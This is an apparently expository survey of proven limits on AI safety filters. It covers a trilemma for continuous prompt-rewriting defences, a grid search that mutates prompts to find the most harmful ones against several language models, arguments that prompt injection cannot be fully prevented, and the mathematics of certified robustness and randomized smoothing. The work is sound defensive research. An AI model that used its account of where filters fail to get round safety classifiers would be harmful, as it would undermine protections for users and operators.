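Since D leaves z in place, D(x) is at most K · dist(x, z) away from z. The score falls by at most L per unit of distance, so the score of D(x) is at most LK · dist(x, z) below the score of z. This limits how far below the threshold the filter can push prompts near z, but it could still push all the unsafe ones slightly below the threshold.

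Bhatt and colleagues add that prompts with scores between τ − ε and τ fill a volume of at least V_n(ε/4L)^n, where V_n is the volume of the unit ball in n dimensions. For ε = 0.1 and L = 1, this lower bound is about 0.002 in two dimensions and about 10^−200 in 100 dimensions. The true volume can be much larger. If the score is the first coordinate of a point in the unit cube, the region between τ − ε and τ has volume 0.1 in any number of dimensions. But even a large region wouldn't be evidence that the filter fails, because nearly all the prompts in it score below τ, which means they are safe and the filter is supposed to leave them unchanged.

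The other theorem does concern unsafe prompts. Let ℓ be the largest change in score per unit of distance along any of the filter's own moves, from x to D(x). The filter moves x by at most (K + 1) · dist(x, z), so it can lower the score by at most ℓ(K + 1) · dist(x, z). Any prompt with

f(x) > τ + ℓ(K + 1) · dist(x, z)

therefore remains unsafe. If one such prompt exists, a whole region of them does, with positive volume. It is enough that, in some direction from z, the score rises faster than ℓ(K + 1) per unit of distance.

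This condition is hard to meet. K is at least 1 because the filter leaves safe prompts unchanged, so the score has to rise faster than 2ℓ. If the filter anywhere moves a prompt straight down the steepest slope, ℓ equals L. The score would then have to rise faster than 2L, but it cannot rise faster than L, so the region is empty. The theorem therefore applies mainly to filters that move prompts in directions that have little effect on harm.

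If G is the steepest slope of f at z, the condition becomes K < G/ℓ − 1. The bound keeps D(x) within ε of the threshold only up to a distance of ε/(LK) from z, and that distance shrinks as K grows. *Defense Dilemma (K\*)*, a page on the project's website, describes the opposite as a second problem for larger K, a widening band of prompts that the filter barely affects.

Bhatt and colleagues checked their theory in Lean 4, a language in which a small program verifies every step of a proof. The formalization has 46 files and about 360 theorems, with no missing steps and only Lean's three standard axioms. It includes a proof that the unsafe region is empty when ℓ = L. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) distinguishes the derivation, which Lean can validate, from its application to a deployed system, which needs its own assumptions. For the trilemma, the main assumptions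 are that prompts form a connected space and that the filter is continuous.

### Real prompts are discrete

The assumptions of continuity and connectedness don't mean much for text under edit distance. A ball of radius one half around a prompt contains only that prompt, so every map between prompts is continuous and the space is not connected. A filter that replaces every harmful prompt with "Hello" and leaves the rest alone therefore has all three properties.

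Bhatt and colleagues prove a separate result for finite sets. If a filter D preserves utility and never gives two prompts the same output, every unsafe prompt stays unsafe. A complete filter that preserves utility must therefore give two different prompts the same output. To prove this, suppose D sends an unsafe prompt u to a safe prompt v. Because D preserves utility, it also sends v to itself, so u and v have the same output.

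The result in *Discrete Impossibility*, another page on the website, is much weaker, although the page presents it as the same impossibility without topology. A complete filter exists, but the model behind it cannot distinguish an originally safe prompt from a cleaned-up attack. Any logging or attack detection therefore has to happen before the rewrite. Ordinary users may also be worse off, since *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* reports that defences against prompt injection impair a model's handling of harmless text that looks like instructions.

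The other way to apply the continuous theorem to text is through the Tietze extension theorem, which extends any finite set of scores to a continuous function on the whole space. *From Discrete to Continuous* concludes that a benchmark with one safe and one unsafe prompt is enough for the impossibility to apply to every continuous defence. Its example has four prompts, scored 0.12, 0.30, 0.76 and 0.95, and a threshold of 0.5.

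The theorem does apply to the extended space, but the failure it guarantees need not occur at any of the four prompts. If each prompt is placed on a line at the position of its score, then f(x) = x. Let D(x) equal x up to x = 0.5, fall in a straight line to 0.12 at x = 0.76, and stay at 0.12 from there on. This filter is continuous, leaves both safe prompts unchanged, and replaces both unsafe ones with the safest of the four. It fails only at 0.5, where there is no prompt.

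### Tests on language models

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, provides the data on three language models. The team placed prompts on a 25-by-25 grid, with one axis for how indirectly a prompt makes its request and the other for how much authority it claims. A search program mutated prompts for 15,000 rounds per model and kept the most harmful one for each cell. Two judge models scored the responses from 0 to 1, and cells above 0.5 counted as unsafe.

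| Model | Filled cells, of 625 | Unsafe cells | Unsafe share of filled cells | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 93.9% | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 64.3% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0% | 0.50 |

These shares describe the worst prompt found in each cell, not the success rates of attacks in general. At this threshold the trilemma does not apply to GPT-5-Mini, because the search found no unsafe prompt. For Llama-3-8B, Bhatt and colleagues estimated a slope of about 5 at the steepest crossing of the threshold. They assumed a hypothetical filter with ℓ of about 1 and K = 1, which meets the condition because 5 is greater than 2.

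They also built new maps to test the theorem about the persistent unsafe region. The largest, for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, has 82 filled cells, 66 of them unsafe. The filter in this test changed nothing, so ℓ is zero and the theorem predicts only that the 66 unsafe cells will remain unsafe, which they did.

Other filters moved cells on the same map. When a filter could move an unsafe cell by at most one grid step, 55 cells remained unsafe. That number fell to 29 with three steps, 3 with five, and zero with eight. These filters are not continuous and have ℓ = L, so their success doesn't contradict the theorem.

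Only one of the filters that moved cells met the steepness condition. It moved cells at 89.5 degrees to the direction in which harm falls fastest, almost exactly along lines of equal harm. The theorem predicted that 3 cells would remain unsafe, and those 3 did, along with 65 others. This is weak confirmation, since a filter that moves prompts in this direction has little chance of making them safer. The filter also moved all 82 cells, including the safe ones, which the theorem requires a filter to leave in place. The map is hardly smooth either, because the score changes by nearly its full range between some neighbouring cells.

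Munshi and colleagues tested three working filters on Llama-3-8B and concluded that the unsafe regions move and shrink but persist. The unsafe share of filled cells hardly changed, but the number of filled cells fell. The last column below shows the product of the two.

| Filter | Filled share of the grid | Unsafe share of filled cells | Originally unsafe cells that stayed unsafe | Unsafe cells, approximately |
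|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 93.9% | – | 370 |
| Perplexity filter | 52.6% | 94.2% | 76.5% | 310 |
| Paraphrase | 50.9% | 89.0% | 70.0% | 283 |
| Constitutional rewriter | 18.7% | 91.5% | 27.3% | 107 |

The constitutional rewriter left about 70% fewer unsafe cells than with no filter, though some cells may be empty only because the search did not reach them. Munshi and colleagues also report no violations of their Lipschitz bound. If distance is measured on the grid, where each cell is 0.04 wide, and L is estimated at 6.75 and K at 13 or more, the bound drops below zero within 0.006 of the safe region. Scores are never negative, so no result farther away could have violated it.

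### Filters outside the theorem

Most safety classifiers block a prompt instead of rewriting it, and the trilemma doesn't cover them. According to *Limitations & Counter-examples* on the project's website, the framework excludes systems that can reject a prompt, as well as discontinuous filters, output filters, safety training and human review.

*Formal Framework* nevertheless argues that production systems are "effectively continuous", partly because a learned classifier computes a continuous score. But the decision to block jumps where the score crosses the threshold. A blog post for practitioners, *The Prompt Injection Impossibility* (2026), goes further and treats the trilemma as a formal proof that nobody can fully solve prompt injection. The trilemma does not prove this, because it is a theorem about continuous rewriting.

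No other group appears to have published a direct reply to the trilemma, but several have argued for limits that don't depend on the filter being continuous. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden flow of information looks legitimate, and that a defender who tightens the rules will block flows that really are legitimate. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) also covers safety training, which the trilemma leaves out. Its theorem applies to models that represent instructions and data in the same space, and it concludes that training can improve their average behaviour but cannot guarantee the worst case.

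*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) gives a result that applies directly to filters that block. Its guard is a program that reads a prompt and the model's output, then blocks or passes the output. If the model can produce any finite string, a perfect guard, meaning one that makes no mistakes, exists exactly when an algorithm can decide which strings the policy forbids. Given such an algorithm, the guard runs it on the output. Conversely, given a perfect guard, one can decide any string by searching for a prompt that produces it and running the guard on the pair.

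Some policies have no such algorithm. For example, no program can determine, for every piece of code, whether running it would ever perform a harmful action. If a policy forbids exactly the code that would, a guard that blocks all of it must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. Amer and colleagues stress that this doesn't set a minimum average error rate, so a guard could still be accurate in ordinary use. The limit doesn't apply if outputs have a maximum length, because a finite list could then contain every forbidden output, though it would be far too long to write down.

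## How much of the input space certified regions can fill

A list of certificates that covered every possible input would also be far too long to write down, and a short calculation gives its minimum length. However many certificates a classifier has, some gap remains around the decision boundary. If the certificates have to be issued one by one in advance, they leave almost the whole space uncovered.

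### Counting certified regions

An image in the CIFAR-10 collection has 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, the input space is a cube of side 1 in 3,072 dimensions, and its volume is 1. When the number of dimensions n is even, an ℓ2 ball of radius r has the volume

π^(n/2) · r^n / (n/2)!

For n = 3,072 and r = 0.5, the calculation runs as follows.

1. π^1536 is about 10^763.6.
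2. 0.5^3072 is about 10^−924.8.
3. 1536! is about 10^4229.2.
4. The volume is therefore about 10^(763.6 − 924.8 − 4229.2), or roughly 10^−4390.

Covering the cube takes at least 10^4390 balls of radius 0.5. Certified balls of this size around all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would fill at most 10^−4386 of it. Even with a radius of 5, each ball would have only about 10^−1318 of the cube's volume. Though tiny relative to the cube, a single ball of radius 0.5 around a mid-toned image contains roughly 10^3000 different images at 256 brightness levels per value.

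For text, one can count prompts directly. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^100, or about 10^470, prompts of exactly 100 tokens. A certificate against up to three substitutions covers the certified prompt and every prompt that differs from it in one, two or three places:

1 + 100 · 49,999 + 4,950 · 49,999² + 161,700 · 49,999³ ≈ 2 × 10^19.

Here 100, 4,950 and 161,700 are the numbers of ways to choose one, two and three places out of 100. Dividing 10^470 by 2 × 10^19 gives a minimum of about 10^450 certified prompts.

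These figures rule out covering the input space with certificates issued in advance, even with faster hardware or a larger test set. The figures do not limit certification on demand, because an operator only needs certificates for the inputs that arrive. For example, a linear classifier might label an image bright if the average m of its colour values is above 0.5, and dark otherwise. The distance from any image to the decision boundary is then √3072 · |m − 0.5|, or about 55.4 · |m − 0.5|. This formula gives the exact radius for every image in the cube without requiring a list of the images.

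### Volume is mostly static

Coverage by volume is the share of uniformly random images that can be certified, and these images look like static. The average of a static image's 3,072 independent colour values is rarely more than 0.01 from 0.5. The brightness classifier can certify an image at radius 0.5 only if that average is at least 0.009 from 0.5. About 8% of static images meet this condition, so the classifier's coverage by volume is about 8%. It can still certify nearly every photograph whose average is not very close to 0.5. For example, a photograph with an average of 0.45 has a certified radius of 2.8.

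Coverage by volume can also overstate how robust a classifier is on photographs. A classifier could give all static the same label and still change its label very close to every photograph. Its coverage by volume would then be almost 100%, but no photograph would be certified. The same problem arises with prompts, since nearly all of the 10^470 strings are gibberish. Coverage by volume therefore depends almost entirely on the classifier's behaviour on noise.

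### Concentration of measure

The brightness classifier does badly on static partly because, in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all points lie close to any set that is not very small. This geometric property, called concentration of measure, affects every classifier. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines it through a concentration function α(ε), the largest share of the space that can lie farther than ε from a set containing at least half the space. On high-dimensional spheres, for example, α falls exponentially as ε grows.

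The simplest case is a Gaussian distribution, in which each of the n numbers in an input is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let E be any set of inputs with probability P(E), and let E_ε be the set of all inputs within ℓ2 distance ε of E. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, as Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, state it, is

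P(E_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P(E)) + ε),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The sets that grow least when one expands them are half-spaces, which means everything on one side of a flat cut, as *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains.

Suppose a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. Adding 2.33 gives 0, and Φ(0) is 50%, so at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error. Adding 4.65 instead gives 2.33 (after rounding), and Φ(2.33) is 99%, so at least 99% of inputs lie within 4.65 of an error, wherever the errors are. A typical input in 3,072 dimensions has a length of about √3072, or 55, so a distance of 4.65 is about 8% of the input's length.

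The number of dimensions does not appear in the inequality, but it matters because the length of a typical input grows with it while the distance to the errors does not. For example, if the errors are all the inputs whose first number is below −2.33, an attacker only has to change the first of the 3,072 numbers.

Making errors rarer helps surprisingly little:

| Probability of an error | Half of inputs are within | 99% of inputs are within |
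|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 4.65 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 6.05 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 8.32 |

The same inequality, applied to the set of inputs a classifier labels harmful, limits certificates even if the classifier makes no errors. If that set has probability 1%, at least 99% of inputs lie within distance 4.65 of it, so at most 1% can be both labelled acceptable and certified at radius 4.65.

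Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a version for points spread uniformly over the unit cube. For ℓ2 distance it has the same form, except that √(2π) · ε, about 2.5ε, replaces ε. Applying it once to each label gives a ceiling on coverage by volume that holds in any number of dimensions:

| Certified radius | The two labels split the cube evenly | 1% of the cube labelled harmful | One millionth labelled harmful |
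|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 98.6% | over 99.99% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 86% | 99.98% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 43% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 0.00005% | 0.4% | 40% |

At small radii, a classifier can almost reach the ceiling for an even split. One that looks at a single colour value and cuts its range in half reaches 80% coverage at radius 0.1. But a safety classifier is unlikely to split the input space evenly, because it would probably give almost all static the same label. The ceiling is then so high that it hardly restricts coverage at the radii researchers usually certify.

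Strings have a counterpart under Hamming distance, the number of places in which two strings of equal length differ. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, take it from the mathematician Michel Talagrand. If the n tokens of a prompt are independent of each other and S is any set of prompts, then the share of prompts within b substitutions of S is at least

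1 − e^(−b²/n) / P(S).

With n = 100 and an error set of probability 1%, changing 31 tokens, almost a third of the prompt, is enough to turn 99% of prompts into errors. For prompts of 10,000 tokens the figure is 304, or 3%, so long prompts are more vulnerable relative to their length. For certificates against three substitutions at 100 tokens, the formula gives a negative number and rules nothing out. The formula also assumes that tokens are drawn independently, which is far from true of language, so the typical prompt it describes is gibberish.

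### Errors that are rare but close

Three groups used such inequalities in 2018 to explain why accurate image classifiers are so easy to fool. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues built a dataset simple enough to analyse completely. Its inputs lie on two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere an input is on. For any classifier with error rate μ on the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. In 500 dimensions, this bound is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million.

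Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points from these spheres in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million random test points. A search that stayed on the inner sphere nevertheless found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. They then trained 60 networks with three different architectures and found that the distance to the nearest error was always close to the theoretical maximum for the network's error rate. The distance could therefore have been much larger only if the networks had made fewer errors.

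The bound describes what follows from a small error rate, but no theorem rules out a classifier with no errors on this dataset. With unlimited training data, a network with a quadratic activation function learned the task perfectly. When trained on a million examples, it made no errors on 20 million random points, even though well over half of its 500 learned coefficients were outside the range that a perfect solution requires. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that produces a nearly perfect and robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data.

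Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody generalize the argument to every space with concentration of measure. Their proof needs only the concentration function α and an error set with probability greater than α(b).

1. Suppose that at most half of all inputs lie within b of an error. Call the remaining inputs S, so S has probability at least one half.
2. By the definition of α, all but a share α(b) of the space lies within b of S.
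3. The errors have a greater probability than α(b), so at least one error lies within b of some input in S. But S contains only inputs farther than b from any error, which is a contradiction.
4. More than half of all inputs therefore lie within b of an error. Expanding that half by a further distance c reaches all but a share α(c) of the space.

An attacker also has to find the nearby errors. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) proves that an algorithm can find these nearby errors in polynomial time when the parts of an input are independent and errors are not vanishingly rare.

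These results all concern inputs drawn from a spread-out distribution. Adding Gaussian noise to a single photograph and applying the inequality to the noisy copies avoids the question of what real data look like. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 0.1 per colour value and a classifier gets 1% of the copies wrong. At least half of the copies then lie within 0.23 of an error, although the noise itself moves the photograph by about 5.5. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* uses the inequality in this way to connect errors in noise with small adversarial changes. The conclusion applies to the noisy copies, and the clean photograph may be farther from any error.

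Another approach places the randomness in the network. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples at any constant depth and any width. The proof uses an inequality about rotations and does not require spread-out data, but it covers only untrained networks, which nobody deploys as safety classifiers.

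### Whether real images are spread out enough

Shafahi and colleagues include the shape of the data explicitly in their theorem for the cube. Take a class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube, and let U be the highest density of that class relative to a uniform distribution. The probability that a random member of the class is misclassified, or has a differently labelled input within ℓ2 distance ε, is at least

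1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε).

If the class is spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and the bound is already 99.97% at a radius of 1. U is far larger for photographs. Suppose each colour value can be predicted from the rest of the picture to within a tenth of its range. The class then occupies about 10^−3072 of the cube, and U is at least 10^3072. The bound stays below zero, and so rules out nothing, until ε reaches about 33.5. That is larger than any radius that researchers certify, and larger than the typical distance of 22.6 between two images of static.

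If the data lie on a surface with no volume, U is infinite. For this case, Shafahi and colleagues suggest thickening the surface with a little noise before applying the theorem. This makes U finite, but noise of up to 0.05 in either direction around a single image again fills only 10^−3072 of the cube. The bound would be useful only if the thickened class contained an astronomical number of clearly different images.

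Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether the number of dimensions matters by itself. They enlarged the handwritten digits of MNIST by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that if every classifier for the original images is vulnerable to changes of size ε, then every classifier for images twice as wide and high is vulnerable to changes of size 2ε, and vice versa. The enlarged images are also twice as long as vectors, so the changes stay the same size relative to the images. Digits of 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 values, about as many as a CIFAR-10 image, yet CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without training against attacks. They attribute part of this to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images, which lowers U.

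The theorem gives no better bound for ℓ∞ distance on the cube than for ℓ2. An ℓ∞ change of 1 can turn any image into any other, so only much smaller values of ε are of interest, and for those values the bound is mostly trivial.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured concentration on image datasets in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They defined intrinsic robustness as the highest robustness possible for any classifier with at least a given error rate. To estimate it, they searched for a set that contains the required share of the images but takes in as few others as possible when expanded by ε. A classifier that made errors only in such a set would be robust almost everywhere else. In most settings, they found a large gap between this limit and the robustness of the best robustly trained models of the time.

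Prescott and colleagues improved the search by considering half-spaces. For CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, they raised the estimate of intrinsic robustness from about 82% to above 93%. Apart from sampling error, a better search can only raise such an estimate, because each slowly growing set it finds shows that a certain level of robustness is possible. They conclude that concentration is not the main reason existing classifiers are weak on these images. They did not produce a classifier that reaches 93%, and learning one may be much harder than proving that it could exist.

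Greater robustness is possible when data vary much more in some directions than in others. For a stretched Gaussian distribution and ℓ2 distance, Prescott and colleagues prove that one has to divide ε by the largest standard deviation in any direction. If that is 10, the distance of 4.65 in the earlier example becomes 46.5. Gilmer and colleagues observed the effect on MNIST. A half-space cut across the direction in which the digits vary most contained 1% of them, and the average distance to it was 6.59. A half-space cut across a direction in which the digits hardly vary contained only 0.01% of them, but the average distance to it was 0.084. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was 1.3, so the geometry of the data alone would have permitted a much larger distance.

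In 2026 mathematicians considerably extended the range of distributions known to show concentration. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) cites a proof by Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec of the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture. A distribution is log-concave if the density midway between two points is at least the geometric mean of the densities at those points. Gaussians are log-concave, and so is the uniform distribution on any convex shape. According to the conjecture, half-spaces have the smallest boundary for their probability under every log-concave distribution, up to a constant factor that doesn't depend on the dimension. Isoperimetry is also an assumption about the data in the proofs of the "laws of robustness", theorems that relate a model's size to how smoothly it can fit its training data. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains why the proofs need this assumption.

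The distribution of photographs is not log-concave, however, because the midpoint of two photographs is a double exposure, which is much rarer than an ordinary photograph. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly treats the bound for spheres as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### Data confined to small sets

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) derive a positive result from the dependence on density. They call a distribution concentrated if it places nearly all its probability on a set of very small volume. This is almost the opposite of the earlier use of the word, since the uniform distribution on a sphere has strong concentration of measure but is not confined to a small set.

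Their first theorem is that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated in this sense. The data lie in a ball of radius 1. If a classifier assigns the region A to one class, the robust inputs of that class must all lie in the part of A at least ε from its edge. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality implies that this part has at most (1 − ε)^n of A's volume, which is about 10^−141 for ε = 0.1 and n = 3,072.

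This theorem adds something only if the region A is much smaller than the whole unit ball. Pal and colleagues assume that an attack of size ε cannot push an input out of the unit ball, so all the data lie in a ball of radius 1 − ε, which has only (1 − ε)^n of the unit ball's volume. For a larger A, most of the lost volume lies near the outer edge of the space, where there are no data, and has nothing to do with the decision boundary.

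Conversely, suppose each class k has a set S_k that contains all but a share δ of the class's inputs, and at most a share γ of the class's inputs lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier assigns an input's correct label to every point within ε of that input, for all but at most a share δ + γ of inputs. One such classifier assigns label k to every point within ε of S_k, except points also within ε of another class's set.

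Pal and colleagues give an example on a sphere in which one class is concentrated around a pole, with infinite peak density, so the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues gives no information. A flat cut separates the classes, but half of the concentrated class still has a differently labelled point within 0.05, because the class extends 0.1 from the pole and its members' distances from the pole are distributed uniformly. The classes are much better separated when they are concentrated around opposite poles.

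Pal and colleagues expect natural photographs to satisfy the separation condition, because a small change to a picture of a dog does not turn it into a picture of a cat. They checked this on the CIFAR-10 test set but treated its 10,000 images as the entire distribution, so the result does not extend to new images.

The theorem does not show how to find the sets S_k. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, explain why thin data can make them harder to find. If the data lie on a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space, many directions lead off the surface, and a learned classifier can be right everywhere on it and wrong just beside it. They also prove that training against attacks in balls around the data uses examples inefficiently. Thin data therefore allow a robust classifier to exist but give little information about the points around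 them.

When the structure of the data is known, certified regions can be much larger than balls. Pal and colleagues assume that each class lies near a low-dimensional flat subspace, and build a classifier whose certified regions are polyhedra that can extend without limit in some directions. They tested it on MNIST digits scaled to length 1. At a radius of about 0.06, the certified accuracy of an untuned version of randomized smoothing fell below the 10% expected from guessing. Some perturbations of length 0.4 fooled the smoothed classifier but stayed inside the polyhedra, and the new classifier still classified many of the images correctly. Each certificate took 11.7 seconds to compute on one processor. The method assumes that training examples are clean and lie exactly on the subspaces, which may not be true of real data.

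In the proof of the converse theorem, Pal and colleagues give label 1 to every point outside all the expanded sets S_k. For a safety classifier, this default is the most important part of the construction. It doesn't affect their result, which counts only inputs from the data distribution. But an image of static is typically at least 16 away from any given photograph, so all ordinary static gets the default label, as does anything else an attacker makes that is far from the data. The classifier passes all of these inputs if label 1 means "acceptable", and if it means "harmful", the classifier blocks every legitimate input that does not resemble the data it was built for.

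## Proven limits of randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing makes no assumption about where the data lie, so an operator can run it on any input, including random static or an attacker's input. It also works with any underlying classifier, however large or erratic. But several proven limits restrict the certified radius. The formulas below apply to Gaussian noise added to lists of numbers, and text needs other kinds of noise.

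### How the vote gives a radius

Randomized smoothing turns an existing classifier f, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier g, which returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of the input x. Each copy adds independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to every number in x. Suppose there are two labels, and f gives label A to a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. The certified radius depends on how much an attacker can reduce this share by moving x.

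1. Let S be the set of points that f labels A. The noisy copies of x form a cloud, and a share p of the cloud lies in S.
2. If the attacker moves x by a distance t, the whole cloud moves by t, but S stays where it is.
3. Nobody knows the shape of S, so the certificate has to hold for the shape that loses the most votes. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the best way to tell two distributions apart, implies that this is a half-space whose flat edge is at right angles to the attacker's move.
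4. A half-space that contains a share p of the cloud has its edge at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. (As before, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.) After the move, the edge is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − t away, so A's share of the vote is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ).
5. This share stays above one half as long as t is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is therefore the certified radius.

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the radius is 1.16. Label A keeps at least 91% of the vote at distance 0.5 and at least 63% at distance 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, dividing the radius by √3072 gives an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.021, or about five brightness steps out of 255.

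With more than two labels, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where p_A and p_B are the shares of the top label and the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from these shares alone. For any longer change to the input, some base classifier with the same shares has a smoothed label that changes.

Smoothing can also make a classifier worse by removing a harmful region that is narrow compared with σ. Suppose each input is a single number, and f correctly labels the numbers between 0.4 and 0.6 harmful and all others acceptable. With σ = 0.5, only 16% of the noisy copies of 0.5 land in the harmful interval. The smoothed classifier therefore labels 0.5 acceptable, with a valid certificate of radius 0.5, and it labels every other number acceptable too.

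### Near-ties and the gap

Steps 3 and 4 apply to any two inputs, in either order. If the inputs are a distance t apart, their values of σΦ⁻¹(p), and therefore their exact radii, differ by at most t. For example, an input 0.5 away from one with radius 1.16 has a radius of at least 0.66.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) and *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) prove this property for any base function with values between 0 and 1, such as a safety classifier's harm score. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) extends it to networks that output features instead of labels.

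With two labels, the exact radius is positive at every input except a tie. This agrees with the connectedness lemma, because a smoothed classifier that uses both labels on a connected space must have ties somewhere. If the operator requires a fixed radius ε, the gap consists of all inputs where the top label's share is below Φ(ε/σ). Some of these inputs are far from a tie in the everyday sense:

| Required radius | Share needed, σ = 0.25 | Share needed, σ = 0.5 | Share needed, σ = 1 |
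|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65.5% | 57.9% | 54.0% |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| 1 | 99.997% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 2 | practically 100% | 99.997% | 97.7% |

Adding more noise lowers the share of noisy copies that must get the same label to certify a given radius, but it also obscures detail the classifier uses. In the ImageNet experiments of Cohen and colleagues, ordinary accuracy fell from 67% to 44% as the noise's standard deviation σ rose from 0.25 to 1.

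Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can also aim for a near-tie, since a change slightly shorter than the certified radius may push the vote close to 50–50. The label of g stays the same, but a program that estimates the vote from a sample cannot determine which label leads, so it abstains. Their prediction program abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet photographs when it used 100 noisy copies per image, and on 1% when it used 10,000.

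A possible remedy is to certify a smaller radius, within which the top label keeps a clear lead. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026), which extends smoothing to inputs with both continuous and discrete parts, does this with a threshold τ. For Gaussian noise, the radius becomes σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(τ)). With τ = 0.6, the radius of 1.16 in the example falls to 1.04, and within it the label keeps at least 60% of the vote. With a higher threshold, fewer inputs get a certificate at a given radius.

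### The price of sampling

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large neural network, so a certification program has to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues' program picks a likely leading label from 100 noisy copies of the input, then counts how often that label occurs among 100,000 fresh ones. It uses the count to calculate a lower bound on p that is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001. If the bound is above one half, the program reports the corresponding radius. Otherwise it abstains.

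Estimating the probability of label A from a large sample of noisy copies reduces the certified radius only slightly. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies get label A, the lower bound on that probability is 0.989, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is about 1.145, compared with 1.163 if the probability were known to be 0.99. If 99 of only 100 copies get label A, the bound is 0.911 and the radius is 0.67.

Sampling also puts a ceiling on the radius. Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is only α^(1/n), because a label with exactly that share would win all n votes with probability α. No reported radius can therefore exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). For α = 0.001 the ceiling rises slowly:

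| Noisy copies per input | Largest radius the program can report |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |
| 10,000,000 | 4.83σ |

With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies of each input, the certification program can't certify even a constant classifier beyond a radius of 1.91 at any input. If the required radius were 2, sampling alone would leave the entire input space uncertified.

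At α = 0.001, a million queries can yield up to 1,000 invalid certificates in expectation. An attacker can resubmit the same input until a random sample produces an invalid certificate, and the chance of getting at least one in 1,000 tries can reach 63%. Most of these errors would be tiny, however. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, the chance that the program reports a radius of at least 0.5 when σΦ⁻¹(p) is 0.49 is less than one in a trillion. An operator can therefore protect against nearly all sampling errors by requiring a slightly larger radius than necessary.

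For a finite list of inputs, the probability that any certificate is wrong is at most the sum of the certificates' error probabilities (the union bound). If each of a million certificates has an error probability of 10^−9, they are all valid with probability at least 99.9%. With 100,000 noisy copies per input, requiring this lower error probability reduces the largest certifiable radius only from 3.81σ to 3.53σ. This method does not work for a continuum of inputs, because infinitely many equal error probabilities have no finite sum.

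Because the number of possible digital images is finite, a union bound can in principle cover all of them. There are about 10^7398 images of CIFAR-10 size. If the program draws its noise once, reuses it for every image, and allows an error probability of about 10^−7401 per image, then with probability 99.9% all the certificates it could ever issue for such images are valid. This does not give every image a certificate, and with 100,000 noisy copies per image, it lowers the largest radius the program can certify to about 1.0σ. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, the same approach needs more than 1.2 million copies per image to certify anything.

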